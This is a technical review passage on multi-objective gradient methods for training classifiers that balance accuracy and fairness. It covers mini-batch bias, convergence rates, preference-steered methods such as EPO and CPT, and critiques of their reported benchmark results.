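On standard multi-task benchmarks, the rule did better than PCGrad and MGDA. Ban and Ji measured each method's average drop in performance relative to separate models for each task. On CelebA with 40 tasks, the drop was 0.4% for their rule, 3.2% for PCGrad and 14.9% for MGDA. On Cityscapes, it was 5.2%, 18.3% and 44.1%. They searched for a good α on each benchmark, first among four values and then in steps of 0.1, so using the rule means tuning α instead of weights.

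They also tried a simpler change, replacing each loss with its square root before applying an existing method. This doesn't change the Pareto front, and it cut MGDA's shortfall on Cityscapes from 44.1% to 9.9%. The change would suit the squared covariance, whose square root is the absolute value of C. In a linear model, the gradient of that absolute value keeps its length as C approaches zero, so MGDA would no longer give fairness nearly all the weight just because the model is almost fair. However, the absolute value has a kink at zero, which squaring avoids.

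### Three methods called FairGrad

Ban and Ji call their rule FairGrad, and Wang and Yang later gave the same name to PCGrad's projection in their hospital study. Maheshwari and Perrot (2022) had already used the name in *FairGrad* for a method that aims for fairness between groups of people. Their method trains on a single prediction loss and keeps changing how much each group counts, rather than merging the gradients of two losses.

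After each step, their program measures how much the model favors or disadvantages each group and adds a small fraction of the result, usually 0.01, to that group's multiplier. The multipliers then determine the weights on the groups' losses. Suppose two groups of equal size have error rates of 30% and 10%, and the aim is equal accuracy. The average error rate is 20%, so the first group is 10 points worse than average and the second 10 points better. One step changes the relative weights from 1 and 1 to 1.002 and 0.998. If the gap persisted for 100 steps, the weights would reach 1.2 and 0.8.

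After more than 500 such steps, the second group's weight would turn negative, and the training objective would reward worse predictions for that group. Maheshwari and Perrot allow negative weights and prove that they are sometimes necessary to reach a fair model. VFair's formula for λ prevents negative weights.

Maheshwari and Perrot's FairGrad can use the actual error rates because it never differentiates them. The rates only change the multipliers, and the gradient comes from the ordinary prediction loss. This avoids the inaccuracies of a smooth fairness loss. However, they have no formal guarantee that the alternating updates reach a fair model, or that a fair model exists.

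## 2022 to 2024: why mini-batches break the guarantee, and the repairs

The convergence proof for MGDA assumes that both gradients come from the whole dataset. Most training programs use mini-batches instead, because a pass over millions of records at every step would take too long. A mini-batch gradient is noisy but correct on average. If the weights on the two gradients are fixed, the combined update is also correct on average, and convergence proofs for ordinary stochastic gradient descent rely on this. SMG loses this property because it computes the weights from the same noisy gradients that it then combines.

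### An update that is wrong on average

Suppose a model has one parameter, its utility gradient is always 1, and its mini-batch fairness gradient is 2 or −2 with equal chance. The true fairness gradient is the average, 0, so the model is Pareto stationary and exact MGDA leaves it unchanged.

SMG computes each update from one mini-batch, using the shortest weighted average of the two gradients. In an example where the task gradient is always 1, the fairness gradient is equally likely to be 2 or −2. If it is 2, the weighted averages run from 1 to 2, so the update is 1. If it is −2, they run from −2 to 1, so the update is 0. The average update is therefore 0.5, while the mean gradients, 1 and 0, would give an update of 0. With batches of 4, 16 and 100 independent draws, this error falls to 0.31, 0.19 and 0.08. For large batches, quadrupling the batch size roughly halves the error.

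Liu and Vicente measured this bias in an experiment with two gradients in four dimensions. They generated 3,000 noisy versions of each gradient and drew 10,000 random batches for every batch size. The error in the average update shrank as the batches grew and vanished when a batch contained the whole set.

The bias is not always harmful. In the one-parameter example, the average step lowers the utility loss and leaves the fairness loss unchanged to first order, so noise moves the model off a point where exact MGDA would stall. But the proof of common descent no longer applies to the step.

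### Growing batches

Mercier and colleagues studied a mini-batch version of MGDA in 2018. According to Liu and Vicente, they overlooked the bias and had to rely on strong and unnatural assumptions. Liu and Vicente limit the bias by requiring the average error in each mini-batch gradient to be at most a constant times the step size, plus a term that grows with the gradient.

This condition requires very large batches. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√B for a batch of B records, so B must grow in proportion to one over the squared step size. If the step size shrinks like 1/√k after k steps, the batch must grow in proportion to k, which would make it 10,000 times as large by step 10,000 as at the start.

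Liu and Vicente prove rates like those for a single loss, 1/√k for convex losses and 1/k for strongly convex ones, whose curvature stays above a positive constant. These rates bound a gap in a weighted sum of the losses, not R. The weights change during training, and they acknowledge that the gap in their first theorem could be negative. A further assumption about the weights removes this problem in the strongly convex case.

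The analysis also assumes that the MGDA weights are a Lipschitz function of the gradients, meaning that the weights change by at most a constant times the change in the gradients. *On the Convergence of Stochastic Multi-Objective Gradient Manipulation and Beyond* (Zhou et al., 2022) showed that this is false in general. Suppose the utility gradient is (1, 0). If the fairness gradient is (0.99, 0), it is shorter than the utility gradient and gets all the weight. If the fairness gradient is (1.01, 0), the utility gradient gets all the weight. The two fairness gradients can be arbitrarily close together, and the weights still jump from one extreme to the other.

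In this example, however, the update vector changes only from (0.99, 0) to (1, 0). Chen, Fernando and colleagues (2024) proved in *Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning* that the shortest weighted average always varies continuously with the gradients, though less smoothly than the old assumption required. If no gradient is longer than 1 and none changes by more than 0.01, the update vector changes by at most 0.2.

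They used this result to analyze SMG without the false assumption or convexity. R shrinks like T^(−1/4) after T steps, but the analysis still uses growing batches. *Improved Convergence Rates for Stochastic Multi-Gradient Descent which Close the Gap* gave a faster rate for SMG in 2026.

### When both losses rise

Zhou and colleagues also constructed a problem on which SMG moves in the wrong direction. The model has two parameters, x and y, with x between −1 and 1 and y at least 0. At each step, the first loss is the squared distance from (x, y) to either (−1, 2) or (−5, −2), with equal probability. The second loss is the squared distance to either (1, 2) or (5, −2). Apart from a constant, the average losses are the squared distances to (−3, 0) and (3, 0), so the Pareto-optimal models are those with y = 0.

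At (0, 0.4), the true gradients are (6, 0.8) and (−6, 0.8). Exact MGDA steps against (0, 0.8), which lowers y and both losses. SMG draws one of four equally likely pairs of gradients, and the vector it steps against averages about (0, −0.25). A step of size η therefore raises y and increases each loss by about 0.2η on average. With x at 0, SMG's average movement stops only at y = 6/11, well away from the Pareto-optimal models. Zhou and colleagues prove that, near the Pareto-optimal set, PCGrad and CAGrad (which keeps the update close to the average gradient) also move away from the set on average.

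The failure depends on drawing the noise for the two losses independently. If a single draw sets both gradients, so that (−1, 2) always comes with (1, 2) and (−5, −2) with (5, −2), SMG's average update at (0, 0.4) is exactly (0, 0.8). Programs for fair training often compute both losses on the same mini-batch, so this example may overstate the bias in their updates. But sharing a batch doesn't remove the bias in general. The average update is still wrong in the one-parameter example, where only the fairness gradient is noisy.

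### Averaging the weights

Zhou and colleagues' repair is CR-MOGM, short for correlation-reduced multi-objective gradient manipulation. The program computes weights from the current mini-batch with MGDA, PCGrad or CAGrad, but does not use them directly. It mixes them into a running average:

new weights = a × previous weights + (1 − a) × weights from this batch.

It then applies the new weights to the mini-batch gradients. When a is close to 1, the current batch has little influence on the weights, so the weights are almost uncorrelated with the noise in the gradients.

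In the one-parameter example, MGDA gives utility a weight of 1 when the fairness gradient is 2 and a weight of 2/3 when it is −2, for an average of 5/6. The fairness gradient averages zero, so if the weights did not depend on the noise, the average update would also be 5/6, or about 0.83. The correlation between the weights and the noise lowers it to 0.5. With a = 0.9 and a previous weight of 5/6, the average update is 0.80, so most of the correlation's effect is gone.

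But 0.80 is even further from exact MGDA's update of zero. CR-MOGM makes the update a nearly correct gradient for a weighted sum of the losses, with weights that can differ from MGDA's. Training can still converge to a Pareto-stationary point, as it can with fixed weights.

In the convergence result, the step size shrinks like 1/√k, and a approaches 1 quickly enough that the weights change by at most about k^(−3/2) at step k. With two losses, these limits add up to a total change in the utility weight of at most 0.1 over all training after step 100, and at most 0.01 after step 10,000. Zhou and colleagues describe the late stage of their method as close to training with fixed weights.

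Zhou and colleagues prove that R shrinks like T^(−1/2) for nonconvex losses. They state the rate as T^(−1/4) because they measure the length instead of its square. The proof requires smooth losses with bounded values and gradients, and mini-batch gradients that are correct on average.

The repair helped most when the batches were small. On MultiMNIST, the final losses for the left and right digits were:

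| Digit and method | Batches of 8 | Batches of 4 | Batches of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, MGDA | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Left, averaged weights | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Right, MGDA | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Right, averaged weights | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

On Cityscapes, averaging the weights raised MGDA's pixel-label overlap score from 66.3% to 73.2% but PCGrad's only from 75.3% to 75.4%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that PCGrad is less vulnerable to noise because it changes the gradients only when they conflict. Each figure is an average of three runs. The tables do not include fixed weights, which would be a useful comparison because the averaged weights barely change late in training.

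### Averaging the gradients

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning*, reduce the noise before computing the weights. Their method is MoCo, for multi-objective gradient with correction. It keeps a tracked gradient for each loss, which is a running average of that loss's mini-batch gradients. At each step, the program does the following:

1. Move each tracked gradient a fraction β of the way towards the newest mini-batch gradient.
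2. Shift the weights a little in the direction that shortens the weighted average of the tracked gradients.
3. Step against that weighted average.

A small additional penalty on the weights keeps the best weights unique and prevents sudden jumps like the one in Zhou and colleagues' example.

Suppose the parameter in the one-parameter example stays fixed while the program tracks the gradients with β = 0.1. The tracked fairness gradient typically differs from its true value of zero by about 0.46, compared with 2 for a single mini-batch. Solving MGDA exactly with the tracked gradients gives an average update of about 0.18, down from 0.5, and β = 0.01 reduces it to about 0.06. Unlike averaged weights, tracked gradients therefore bring the update closer to that of exact MGDA.

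The drawback is that each tracked gradient lags behind the current one because it includes gradients from earlier parameter values, so the parameters must move slowly enough for the average to keep up. The program also has to store an extra vector for each loss, with one entry per parameter.

The guaranteed rate is slow. Without assuming bounded loss values, Fernando and colleagues prove that the average R over T steps shrinks like T^(−1/10). Ignoring constants, halving this bound takes 1,024 times as many steps. If the loss values are bounded, the rate improves to T^(−2/5) or T^(−1/2), depending on how accurate the mini-batch gradients are on average. The proofs allow some bias in these gradients, provided it shrinks as the planned number of steps grows.

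Fernando and colleagues tested MoCo on Cityscapes, where it performed 9.9% worse on average than separate models. The shortfall was 11.6% for CAGrad and larger for PCGrad and MGDA. In a reinforcement learning test with ten robot tasks, MoCo's success rate was 75%, compared with 72% for PCGrad and 83% for CAGrad. Adding gradient tracking to CAGrad raised its rate to 86%, though the difference is within the variation across the five runs.

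### Two independent samples

Chen, Fernando and colleagues found a way to remove the bias from the search for weights without tracking gradients. Their method is MoDo, for multi-objective gradient with double sampling. Like MoCo, it changes the weights by small steps. For two losses, the slope of ½‖v‖² with respect to the utility weight w is

(g_u − g_f) · v, where v = w g_u + (1 − w) g_f.

The slope is a product of two noisy quantities. If both come from the same batch, the noise is multiplied by itself and does not average out. In the one-parameter example, the best weight is w = 0, where the true slope is (1 − 0) × 0 = 0. If the batch gives a fairness gradient of 2, the estimated slope is (1 − 2) × 2 = −2. If it gives −2, the estimate is (1 + 2) × (−2) = −6. The average estimate is −4, so the program would raise w and settle around 0.8.

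MoDo takes the two factors from independent batches, so the average of their product is the product of their averages, which here is 1 × 0 = 0. After updating the weights, MoDo steps against the weighted mini-batch gradients. The weights move in the right direction on average, although no single step uses the exact MGDA weights.

Xiao, Ban and Ji (2023) developed a similar method, SDMGrad, at about the same time in *Direction-oriented Multi-objective Learning*. At each step, it starts from the previous step's weights and updates them several times, using two independent batches for each update. It then draws another batch to update the parameters.

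SDMGrad can also pull the update towards the gradient of a chosen weighted sum of the losses, such as their average. The update vector is a weighted average of the gradients plus κ times that target gradient, with the weights chosen to make the total as short as possible. In the running example, where g_u = (4, 0) and g_f = (−1, 1), the gradient of the average loss is (1.5, 0.5). With κ = 0 the method is MGDA. With κ = 1 the update vector is (0.5, 1.5), which lowers the utility loss by 2η and the fairness loss by η. If κ is above 2, the fairness loss rises. A large κ therefore removes the guarantee that both losses fall and makes the method behave like gradient descent on the average loss.

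### Comparing the rates

Comparing these guarantees takes some care because papers measure convergence in slightly different ways, as *PSMGD* (2024) notes. For example, *Mirror descent method for stochastic multi-objective optimization* (2024) gives CR-MOGM's rate as T^(−1/4), which is the rate for the length. Fernando and colleagues also changed MoCo's step sizes in a 2024 revision, which altered some of its rates, so comparison tables can list different rates for the same theorem.

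All rates below are for R, the squared length. They hold for smooth losses with bounded gradients, batches of constant size, and mini-batch gradients that are correct on average.

| Method | Bounded loss values required | Rate for R | Update approaches exact MGDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CR-MOGM | Yes | T^(−1/2) | Not guaranteed |
| MoCo | Yes | T^(−1/2) | Not guaranteed |
| MoCo | No | T^(−1/10) | Yes |
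| MoDo, small weight steps | No | T^(−1/2) | Not guaranteed |
| MoDo, larger weight steps | No | T^(−1/4) | Yes |

Chen, Fernando and colleagues improve MoCo's slowest rate to T^(−1/8) in their own analysis. Xiao and colleagues report that SDMGrad has the same dependence on sample size as the fastest methods in the table. Their result also doesn't require bounded loss values.

The best rate, T^(−1/2), equals the standard rate for stochastic gradient descent on one nonconvex loss. The methods that achieve it are not guaranteed to produce updates close to MGDA's. Fixed weights also achieve this rate, because they combine the two losses into one. The theorems that prove faster rates therefore show that a method can change the weights and still converge, but they do not show that each step lowers both losses.

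Staying close to the MGDA direction takes much more data. Xiao and colleagues calculate that getting within a distance ε of it while also approaching Pareto stationarity takes on the order of ε^(−6) samples for SDMGrad, ε^(−8) for MoDo and ε^(−10) for MoCo. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is 1 million, 100 million and 10 billion samples, respectively.

### Optimization, generalization and conflict avoidance

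A low R on the training data does not guarantee a low R on new data. Chen, Fernando and colleagues therefore study three quantities together:

- Optimization error is the length of the shortest weighted average of the gradients on the training data, which is the square root of R.
- Generalization error is how much larger this length is on the whole population than on the training data.
- Conflict-avoidance distance is how far the average update is from the MGDA direction on the full training set.

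The aim is to keep all three small, but the same settings do not suit all of them. MoDo's main setting is γ, the step size for the weights. If γ is zero, the weights stay fixed, and if it is large, they follow the current gradients closely, as in MGDA.

Increasing γ, the step size for the weights, adds noise, so for nonconvex losses the bound on optimization error includes a term that grows like √γ. But conflict avoidance requires γ to be much larger than the step size for the parameters, so that the weights adjust quickly enough as the gradients change. More training steps reduce the optimization error, but the bound on generalization error grows like √(T/n), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of training records.

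If the weights change in small steps and training runs for about n^(2/3) steps, where n is the number of records, the bound on the length of the combined gradient for the population shrinks like n^(−1/6). Fixed weights give the same bound. If the update must also approach the MGDA direction, the best settings reported need about n^(4/5) steps, and the bound shrinks like n^(−1/10). With a million records and constants ignored, the bound is 0.10 after 10,000 steps in the first case and 0.25 after about 63,000 steps in the second.

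Avoiding conflict between the gradients loosens the bound more when the losses are strongly convex. The bound is n^(−1/2) with fixed or extremely slow-moving weights, and n^(−1/6) with weights that follow the MGDA direction. For a million records, these are 0.001 and 0.1.

These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that following MGDA gives worse results on any particular dataset. The earlier version of the paper, *Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning* (2023), tested the predictions on a strongly convex problem. Increasing γ raised both the optimization error and the generalization error and brought the update closer to the MGDA direction.

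In a two-parameter example by Chen, Fernando and colleagues, training with fixed weights got stuck from some starting points, whereas MGDA reached the training data's Pareto front from every starting point. But some of MGDA's solutions did worse on the population than the suboptimal solutions from fixed weights. With a carefully chosen γ, MoDo reached the front and generalized well.

### Do fairness losses meet the assumptions?

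This part applies the assumptions of the papers above to common fairness losses, starting with the assumption that a mini-batch gradient is correct on average. The calculations do not come from those papers.

This is true of the logistic loss because it is an average over applicants. The squared covariance is the square of an average. Suppose the program draws B applicants independently, computes the covariance Ĉ from them using the group share ā of the full dataset, and squares it. Then

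average of Ĉ² = C² + V/B,

where V is the variance of (aᵢ − ā)sᵢ over all applicants. The gradient of the mini-batch loss is therefore generally biased as well, by the gradient of V divided by B.

In the earlier four-applicant example, with scores of 2 for the repayers and −2 for the defaulters, C is zero but V is 1. With batches of 32, the average mini-batch fairness loss is therefore 1/32, or about 0.03.

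For groups of equal size, V equals a quarter of the mean squared score, minus C², so the extra term penalizes large scores. In this example, training on the equal-weight sum with the full dataset would increase the scores' magnitudes without limit. With batches of 32, the average update becomes zero when the scores reach about 3 and −3. All four decisions are still correct, so the bias is harmless here and acts like regularization. It would matter more with smaller batches or a larger weight on fairness.

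Independent samples can remove this bias too. The gradient of C² is 2C∇C, so the program can estimate C on one batch and ∇C on another. MoDo already needs two independent estimates of each gradient, so its weight update would take four batches. An option that needs fewer batches is to average the product of the contributions (aᵢ − ā)sᵢ over all pairs of different applicants in a batch. This average estimates C² without bias, and its gradient is also correct on average.

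MoCo's T^(−1/2) rate holds despite the bias if the batch size B grows with the number of steps T. The theorem allows a squared bias of order T^(−1/2), and the squared bias shrinks like 1/B², so B must grow like T^(1/4). A run with 10,000 times as many steps needs batches 10 times as large, which is much slower growth than SMG's early theory required.

SMG still gets stuck when every score is zero, despite the noise from mini-batches. Ĉ and the fairness gradient are then zero in every possible batch, so SMG gives fairness all the weight and never moves. If every score equals the same nonzero number, Ĉ is zero only in batches whose group shares match those of the full dataset. Other batches give a nonzero fairness gradient, so SMG can escape.

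Smoothness and boundedness depend on the fairness loss. In a linear model, the squared covariance is smooth, but its value and gradient grow without limit as the parameters grow. It meets the boundedness assumptions only if the parameters stay within a bounded region, which Liu and Vicente require. A squared gap between average sigmoid values always lies between 0 and 1, and its gradient is bounded when the features are.

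The absolute gap |C| has a kink at zero, where a fair model should end up. Replacing |C| with √(C² + δ²) smooths the kink, but the curvature at zero is then proportional to 1/δ, so a close approximation, which needs a small δ, requires very small steps. Padh and colleagues' tanh loss has another kink, at the approval threshold, which squaring the gap between the groups would not remove.

Mini-batch bias also affects the absolute value more than the square. For the four applicants, |Ĉ| averages about 0.14 with batches of 32, although the true value is zero. This error shrinks like 1/√B, more slowly than the 1/B rate for the squared covariance.

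Small groups cause a further problem because a batch may contain none of their members. Wang and Yang's treatment data has 183 non-white patients in the positive class, but 57% of random batches of 32 include none of them, as do 11% of batches of 128. The program cannot estimate the group's true-positive rate from such a batch.

If it sets the fairness loss to zero for such batches, the fairness gradient is also zero and SMG takes no step. With batches of 32, more than half of the training steps would do nothing. Following the utility gradient alone on these batches lets the model keep updating but shifts training towards accuracy.

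The covariance for demographic parity, C, is still defined in such cases as long as the program uses the group share ā of the full dataset. A batch from one group then gives a noisy estimate of C, but the estimates are correct on average. For equalized odds, the program can draw a fixed number of people from each combination of group and outcome, and reweight the utility loss to match the full dataset. It could also keep a moving average of each group's statistics across batches, though this introduces some delay. Squaring the estimated gap introduces a bias even when every group appears in every batch.

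## 2021 to 2025: steering training to a chosen trade-off

Less noisy gradients help training reach a Pareto-stationary point, but they don't let the user choose which one. In the earlier example, the utility and fairness losses are half the squared distances to (1, 0) and (−1, 0). A user who wants the utility loss to be four times the fairness loss needs the point (−1/3, 0), where the losses are 0.89 and 0.22. When MGDA starts at (0.8, 1), it stops at (0.8, 0), where the losses are 0.02 and 1.62.

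Fixed weights can reach the desired point because both losses are convex, but the right weights are hard to guess. A ratio of four to one requires weights of 1/3 and 2/3. The natural guess of 1/5 and 4/5 leads to (−0.6, 0), where the utility loss is 16 times the fairness loss. Several methods therefore take the desired ratio as an input, expressed as a reference vector.

### The preference as an extra loss

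Kamani, Forsati and colleagues (2021), in *Pareto Efficient Fairness in Supervised Learning*, turn the preference into another loss. The user chooses positive numbers π_u and π_f, and training should end at a Pareto-optimal model where π_u f_u = π_f f_f. The program converts these two products into shares that add up to one:

p_u = exp(π_u f_u) / (exp(π_u f_u) + exp(π_f f_f)), and p_f = 1 − p_u.

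The extra loss is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of these shares from an even split, p_u log(2p_u) + p_f log(2p_f). It is zero when the products are equal and positive otherwise. The program then runs MGDA on all three losses.

This can stop training too early. Suppose the user wants equal losses in the example above, and the parameters are at (0, 1). Both losses are 1, so the KL term is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. MGDA puts all the weight on that zero gradient and stops, although moving to (0, 0) would halve both losses. The model satisfies the preference but lies off the Pareto front. MGDA also stops at a perfectly fair model that predicts badly, for the same reason.

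Training can also reach the Pareto front at a point other than the chosen trade-off. At (0.8, 0), the utility and fairness gradients point in opposite directions and cancel. MGDA stops there regardless of the KL term's value, even though one loss is 81 times the other.

Kamani and colleagues' algorithm, PB-PDO, handles both cases by switching update rules. If the KL gradient is almost zero, it drops the KL term and runs MGDA on the original losses. If the combined update is much shorter than the KL gradient, it follows the KL gradient alone. At (0.8, 0), such a step lowers the fairness loss by about 0.80η and raises the utility loss by 0.09η, where η is the step size. No step from a Pareto-stationary point can lower both losses to first order, although Kamani and colleagues say PB-PDO uses only descent directions.

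Their convergence theorems cover the basic algorithm without the preference term, not PB-PDO. The theorems also assume that the search for the weights is strongly convex, which requires linearly independent gradients. The KL gradient is always a linear combination of the other two, so the assumption fails whenever the program includes the KL term.

The tests used the Adult and COMPAS datasets and aimed for equal true-positive rates. On Adult, the basic algorithm cut the gap between men and women from 26.2 percentage points to 0.2, while accuracy fell from 81.2% to 79.7%. The better of two constrained methods had a gap of 1.7 points and an accuracy of 79.4%. The COMPAS results may contain a copying error, because the table gives ordinary training the same gap by sex as by race, 0.2643 with a spread of 0.0269.

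Kamani and colleagues ran PB-PDO ten times on Adult with different preferences and kept the intermediate models from each run, which gave them more than 15,000 nondominated models. These models are not necessarily on the true Pareto front, a limitation the researchers criticize in a rival method.

Later methods of this type can still get stuck. *ParetoM³* (2026) compared several, including PNG, on a synthetic problem with five preferences. PNG, which also treats the preference as an objective, missed the preferred point and, for one preference, got stuck away from it.

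### Regions and exact ratios

*Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (Lin, Zhen and colleagues, 2019) introduces PMTL, which uses the preferences as constraints. PMTL divides the possible loss pairs into wedge-shaped regions, one for each reference vector. It first moves the model into the chosen region, then runs MGDA on the losses and on any constraint the model is about to violate. On a synthetic problem with a concave front, ten runs of PMTL spread along the front, while ten runs of MGDA all ended near the middle and 100 runs with fixed weights found only the two ends.

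A limit can also stop training too early. Suppose the utility loss may be at most five times the fairness loss, the model is exactly at that limit, and the gradients are (4, 0) for the utility loss and (1, 0) for the fairness loss. A small step of length η to the left lowers the utility loss by 4η and the fairness loss by η. But five times the fairness loss falls by 5η, so the step would break the limit, and PMTL stops. The model is not Pareto stationary, because both losses could still fall. *Efficient First-Order Optimization on the Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Learning* (2025) proves that solutions of this constrained problem need not be Pareto stationary.

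Exact Pareto optimal (EPO) search aims for a precise ratio between the losses, rather than a region as PMTL does. Mahapatra and Rajan (2021), in *Exact Pareto Optimal Search for Multi-Task Learning*, point out that a method that never raises a loss often can't reach the chosen ratio. For example, moving from losses of 0.02 and 1.62 to 0.5 and 0.5 requires raising the first loss.

EPO therefore chooses the desired changes in the losses first, then looks for an update that produces them. In the running example, the gradients are (4, 0) and (−1, 1) and the losses are 0.60 and 0.05. If the user wants the utility loss to be twice the fairness loss, the nearest pair with that ratio is 0.50 and 0.25. The update vector (0.025, −0.175) moves the losses directly toward that pair, lowering the utility loss by 0.1η and raising the fairness loss by 0.2η. Once the ratio is right, the program preserves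 it by lowering both losses in proportion to their values.

Mahapatra and Rajan prove that EPO converges to the preferred solution under their assumptions. In the example, however, the program by design makes the model less fair on the way to that solution. A lender who wants the fairness loss to be no more than half the utility loss would not want this step, because the model already meets that limit. Like fixed weights, the ratio also depends on the units of the losses.

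### Controllable Pareto Trade-off

*Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents CPT, a method for language classifiers trained on mini-batches. The classification loss is cross-entropy, and the fairness loss is a stand-in for equalized odds. For each label, the fairness loss adds up the absolute differences between each group's average prediction and the overall average.

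The reference vector gives the desired ratio of the fairness loss to the classification loss. A vector of (2, 1) favors accuracy because it allows the fairness loss to be twice as large, and (1, 3) favors fairness. At each step, the program does the following:

1. Update a moving average of each loss's gradient.
2. Compare the losses' shares of their total with the shares in the reference vector. If the KL divergence is above 0.002, follow only the averaged gradient of the loss that is too large for the ratio. This is the correction stage.
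3. Otherwise, prune the averaged gradients by setting the entries for small parameters to zero. Then run MGDA on the fairness loss, the classification loss and the KL divergence.

CPT compares shares of the total loss, so multiplying both losses by the same number has no effect. PB-PDO's KL term depends on the difference between the losses, so with equal preferences, losses of 0.05 and 0.01 give a term of only 0.0002, even though one is five times the other. CPT's KL term for the same losses is 0.24. CPT's threshold is strict enough that, when the user wants equal losses, the MGDA stage runs only if each loss makes up between 46.8% and 53.2% of the total.

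The moving averages work like MoCo's gradient tracking, and they also help with small groups. In the table for Jigsaw, a dataset of online comments, 183 of 19,060 training examples are in both the positive class and the Asian group. About 29% of random batches of 128 contain none of them, but earlier batches still influence the fairness gradient through the moving average. Averaging the gradients doesn't remove the mini-batch bias of an absolute-value loss, however.

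Pruning removes gradient entries whose parameters are small compared with the average parameter. Du and colleagues argue that noise in millions of unimportant entries can distort the inner products that determine MGDA's weights. If the pruned gradients are exact, a nonzero MGDA step still lowers all the losses to first order, because the program updates only the parameters whose entries remain.

But pruning can make MGDA stop too early. Suppose the second parameter in the running example is small. Pruning turns the gradients (4, 0) and (−1, 1) into (4, 0) and (−1, 0), which point in opposite directions, so MGDA on these two losses stops. With the full gradients, R is 8/13, so a step could still lower both losses.

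The correction stage also slows training. It brings the model close to the desired ratio, where the KL gradient is short, and MGDA's update can't be longer than the shortest gradient. Training would stop if the ratio were exactly right. This is the first of the two traps that PB-PDO has a switch for, but CPT has no such switch. In practice, mini-batch noise pushes the ratio off target, and the correction steps then lower one loss at a time. Those steps may account for much of CPT's progress.

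### Tests on comments and biographies

Du and colleagues tested CPT on two tasks. On Jigsaw, the model labels comments as toxic or not, and the groups are racial. On BiasBios, it predicts which of five medical occupations a person has from a short biography, and the groups are men and women. They used six reference vectors and four random seeds. They summarized each method's six models by hypervolume, the area of test-set loss pairs that the models dominate, up to a reference point:

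| Method | Jigsaw | BiasBios |
|---|---|---|
| CPT | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| EPO | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| CPT without pruning | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| CPT without moving averages | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| PMTL | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| MGDA from different starts | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Fixed weights | 0.53 | 0.29 |

CPT beats EPO by 0.01 on each dataset, and pruning helps on one dataset and hurts on the other. The paper doesn't report the spread across the four seeds, so these small differences may be noise. The moving averages add more, 0.03 on both datasets.

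Hypervolume also depends on the reference point. Du and colleagues chose (2, 1) to favor fairness, which they consider harder to optimize. Suppose the first number is for the classification loss and a single model has losses of 0.6 and 0.6. Its hypervolume is 1.4 × 0.4 = 0.56. Lowering the fairness loss by 0.1 adds 0.14, while lowering the classification loss by 0.1 adds only 0.04. With a reference point of (1, 1), either change would add 0.04. A different reference point could easily reverse a hypervolume lead of 0.01.

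The test results for actual decisions are less favorable to CPT. Each cell below gives accuracy and then unfairness, which adds up how far each group's true-positive and false-positive rates are from the overall rates:

| Reference vector | Jigsaw, fixed weights | Jigsaw, CPT | BiasBios, fixed weights | BiasBios, CPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 74.83%, 7.40 | 73.20%, 7.86 | 91.23%, 9.32 | 88.02%, 7.85 |
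| (3, 2) | 74.42%, 6.70 | 72.53%, 5.28 | 91.20%, 8.90 | 86.97%, 7.75 |
| (1, 1) | 74.35%, 5.86 | 72.09%, 3.47 | 91.09%, 8.68 | 85.31%, 7.84 |
| (2, 3) | 74.20%, 5.13 | 71.39%, 2.81 | 90.94%, 7.89 | 83.44%, 7.47 |
| (1, 2) | 74.05%, 5.14 | 70.78%, 2.58 | 90.82%, 7.57 | 81.04%, 6.95 |
| (1, 3) | 50.80%, 0.11 | 69.80%, 2.55 | 90.63%, 7.38 | 75.78%, 4.25 |

On Jigsaw, four of CPT's models have an unfairness of 3.47 or less and an accuracy of about 70% to 72%. With fixed weights, unfairness stays above 5 at every setting but the last, where accuracy is 23.55 points lower than at (1, 1) and little better than chance. A weight between the last two settings might have given a useful model, but six weights are too few to tell.

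On BiasBios, the last fixed-weight model and plain MGDA each beat the same four of CPT's six models on both accuracy and fairness. MGDA has an accuracy of 90.49% and an unfairness of 7.19 at (1, 1). CPT can reach much lower unfairness, but its fairest model is almost 15 points less accurate than MGDA.

Du and colleagues report that MGDA reached almost the same solution from every starting point. But the unfairness of its six models ranged from 8.20 to 12.50 on the Jigsaw test set, so differences of a few points on this measure may mean little.

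They also argue that EPO overfits the training data at (2, 1) and (3, 2), but their table does not support this for actual decisions on Jigsaw. At (2, 1), EPO was more accurate than CPT (73.94% against 73.20%) and fairer (4.92 against 7.86). At (3, 2), it was 1.9 points more accurate and about equally fair.

CPT followed the user's preferences in that accuracy and unfairness both fell almost steadily from the first reference vector to the last, but fixed weights did this too. CPT's trade-off also depends on how much the moving average smooths the fairness gradient, which the user has to tune. With a reference vector of (1, 1), more smoothing lowered the fairness loss and raised the classification loss. One likely reason is that averaging out noise shortens the gradient, and MGDA gives more weight to short gradients.

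A good overall trade-off can hide poor results for one occupation. In samples of ten men and ten women per occupation, changing the reference vector from (2, 1) to (1, 2) closed the gap between male and female surgeons only by making the model worse for both, as the share it identified correctly fell from 50% to 10% for men and from 40% to 10% for women.

### Overlapping groups

A model can treat men and women alike, and Black and white people alike, while treating Black women badly. Suppose a lender approves 25% of Black women, 75% of Black men, 75% of white women and 25% of white men. If the four groups are the same size, the approval rate is 50% for each sex and each race, but the largest gap between the four groups is 50 percentage points.

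Mondal, Ansari and Das (2025), in *APFEx*, train on the gaps between such combined groups. Their fairness loss is the average absolute difference between pairs of groups, using smooth stand-ins for the decisions. The program divides each gradient by an estimate of its loss's maximum and switches between three ways of weighting the gradients:

- Pareto cone projection uses MGDA's weights and scales the update to length 1.
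- Adaptive weighting gives more weight to losses that have recently improved less.
- Pareto set sampling draws the weights at random when training stalls, and blends the resulting update with the previous one.

Random weights can get a model out of a trap, such as the state where every feature weight is zero, but they often raise one of the losses. With two losses, every utility weight between 0 and 1 is equally likely. In the running example, only weights between 1/5 and 1/3 lower both losses, so about 87% of draws give an update that raises one of them, even before the blending.

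### Does the convergence proof hold?

Mondal and colleagues state that the length of the shortest weighted average of the gradients shrinks like 1/√T after T steps. This is equivalent to a rate of 1/T for R, the same as for MGDA with exact gradients. Their proof does not establish this rate for a program that switches between these rules.

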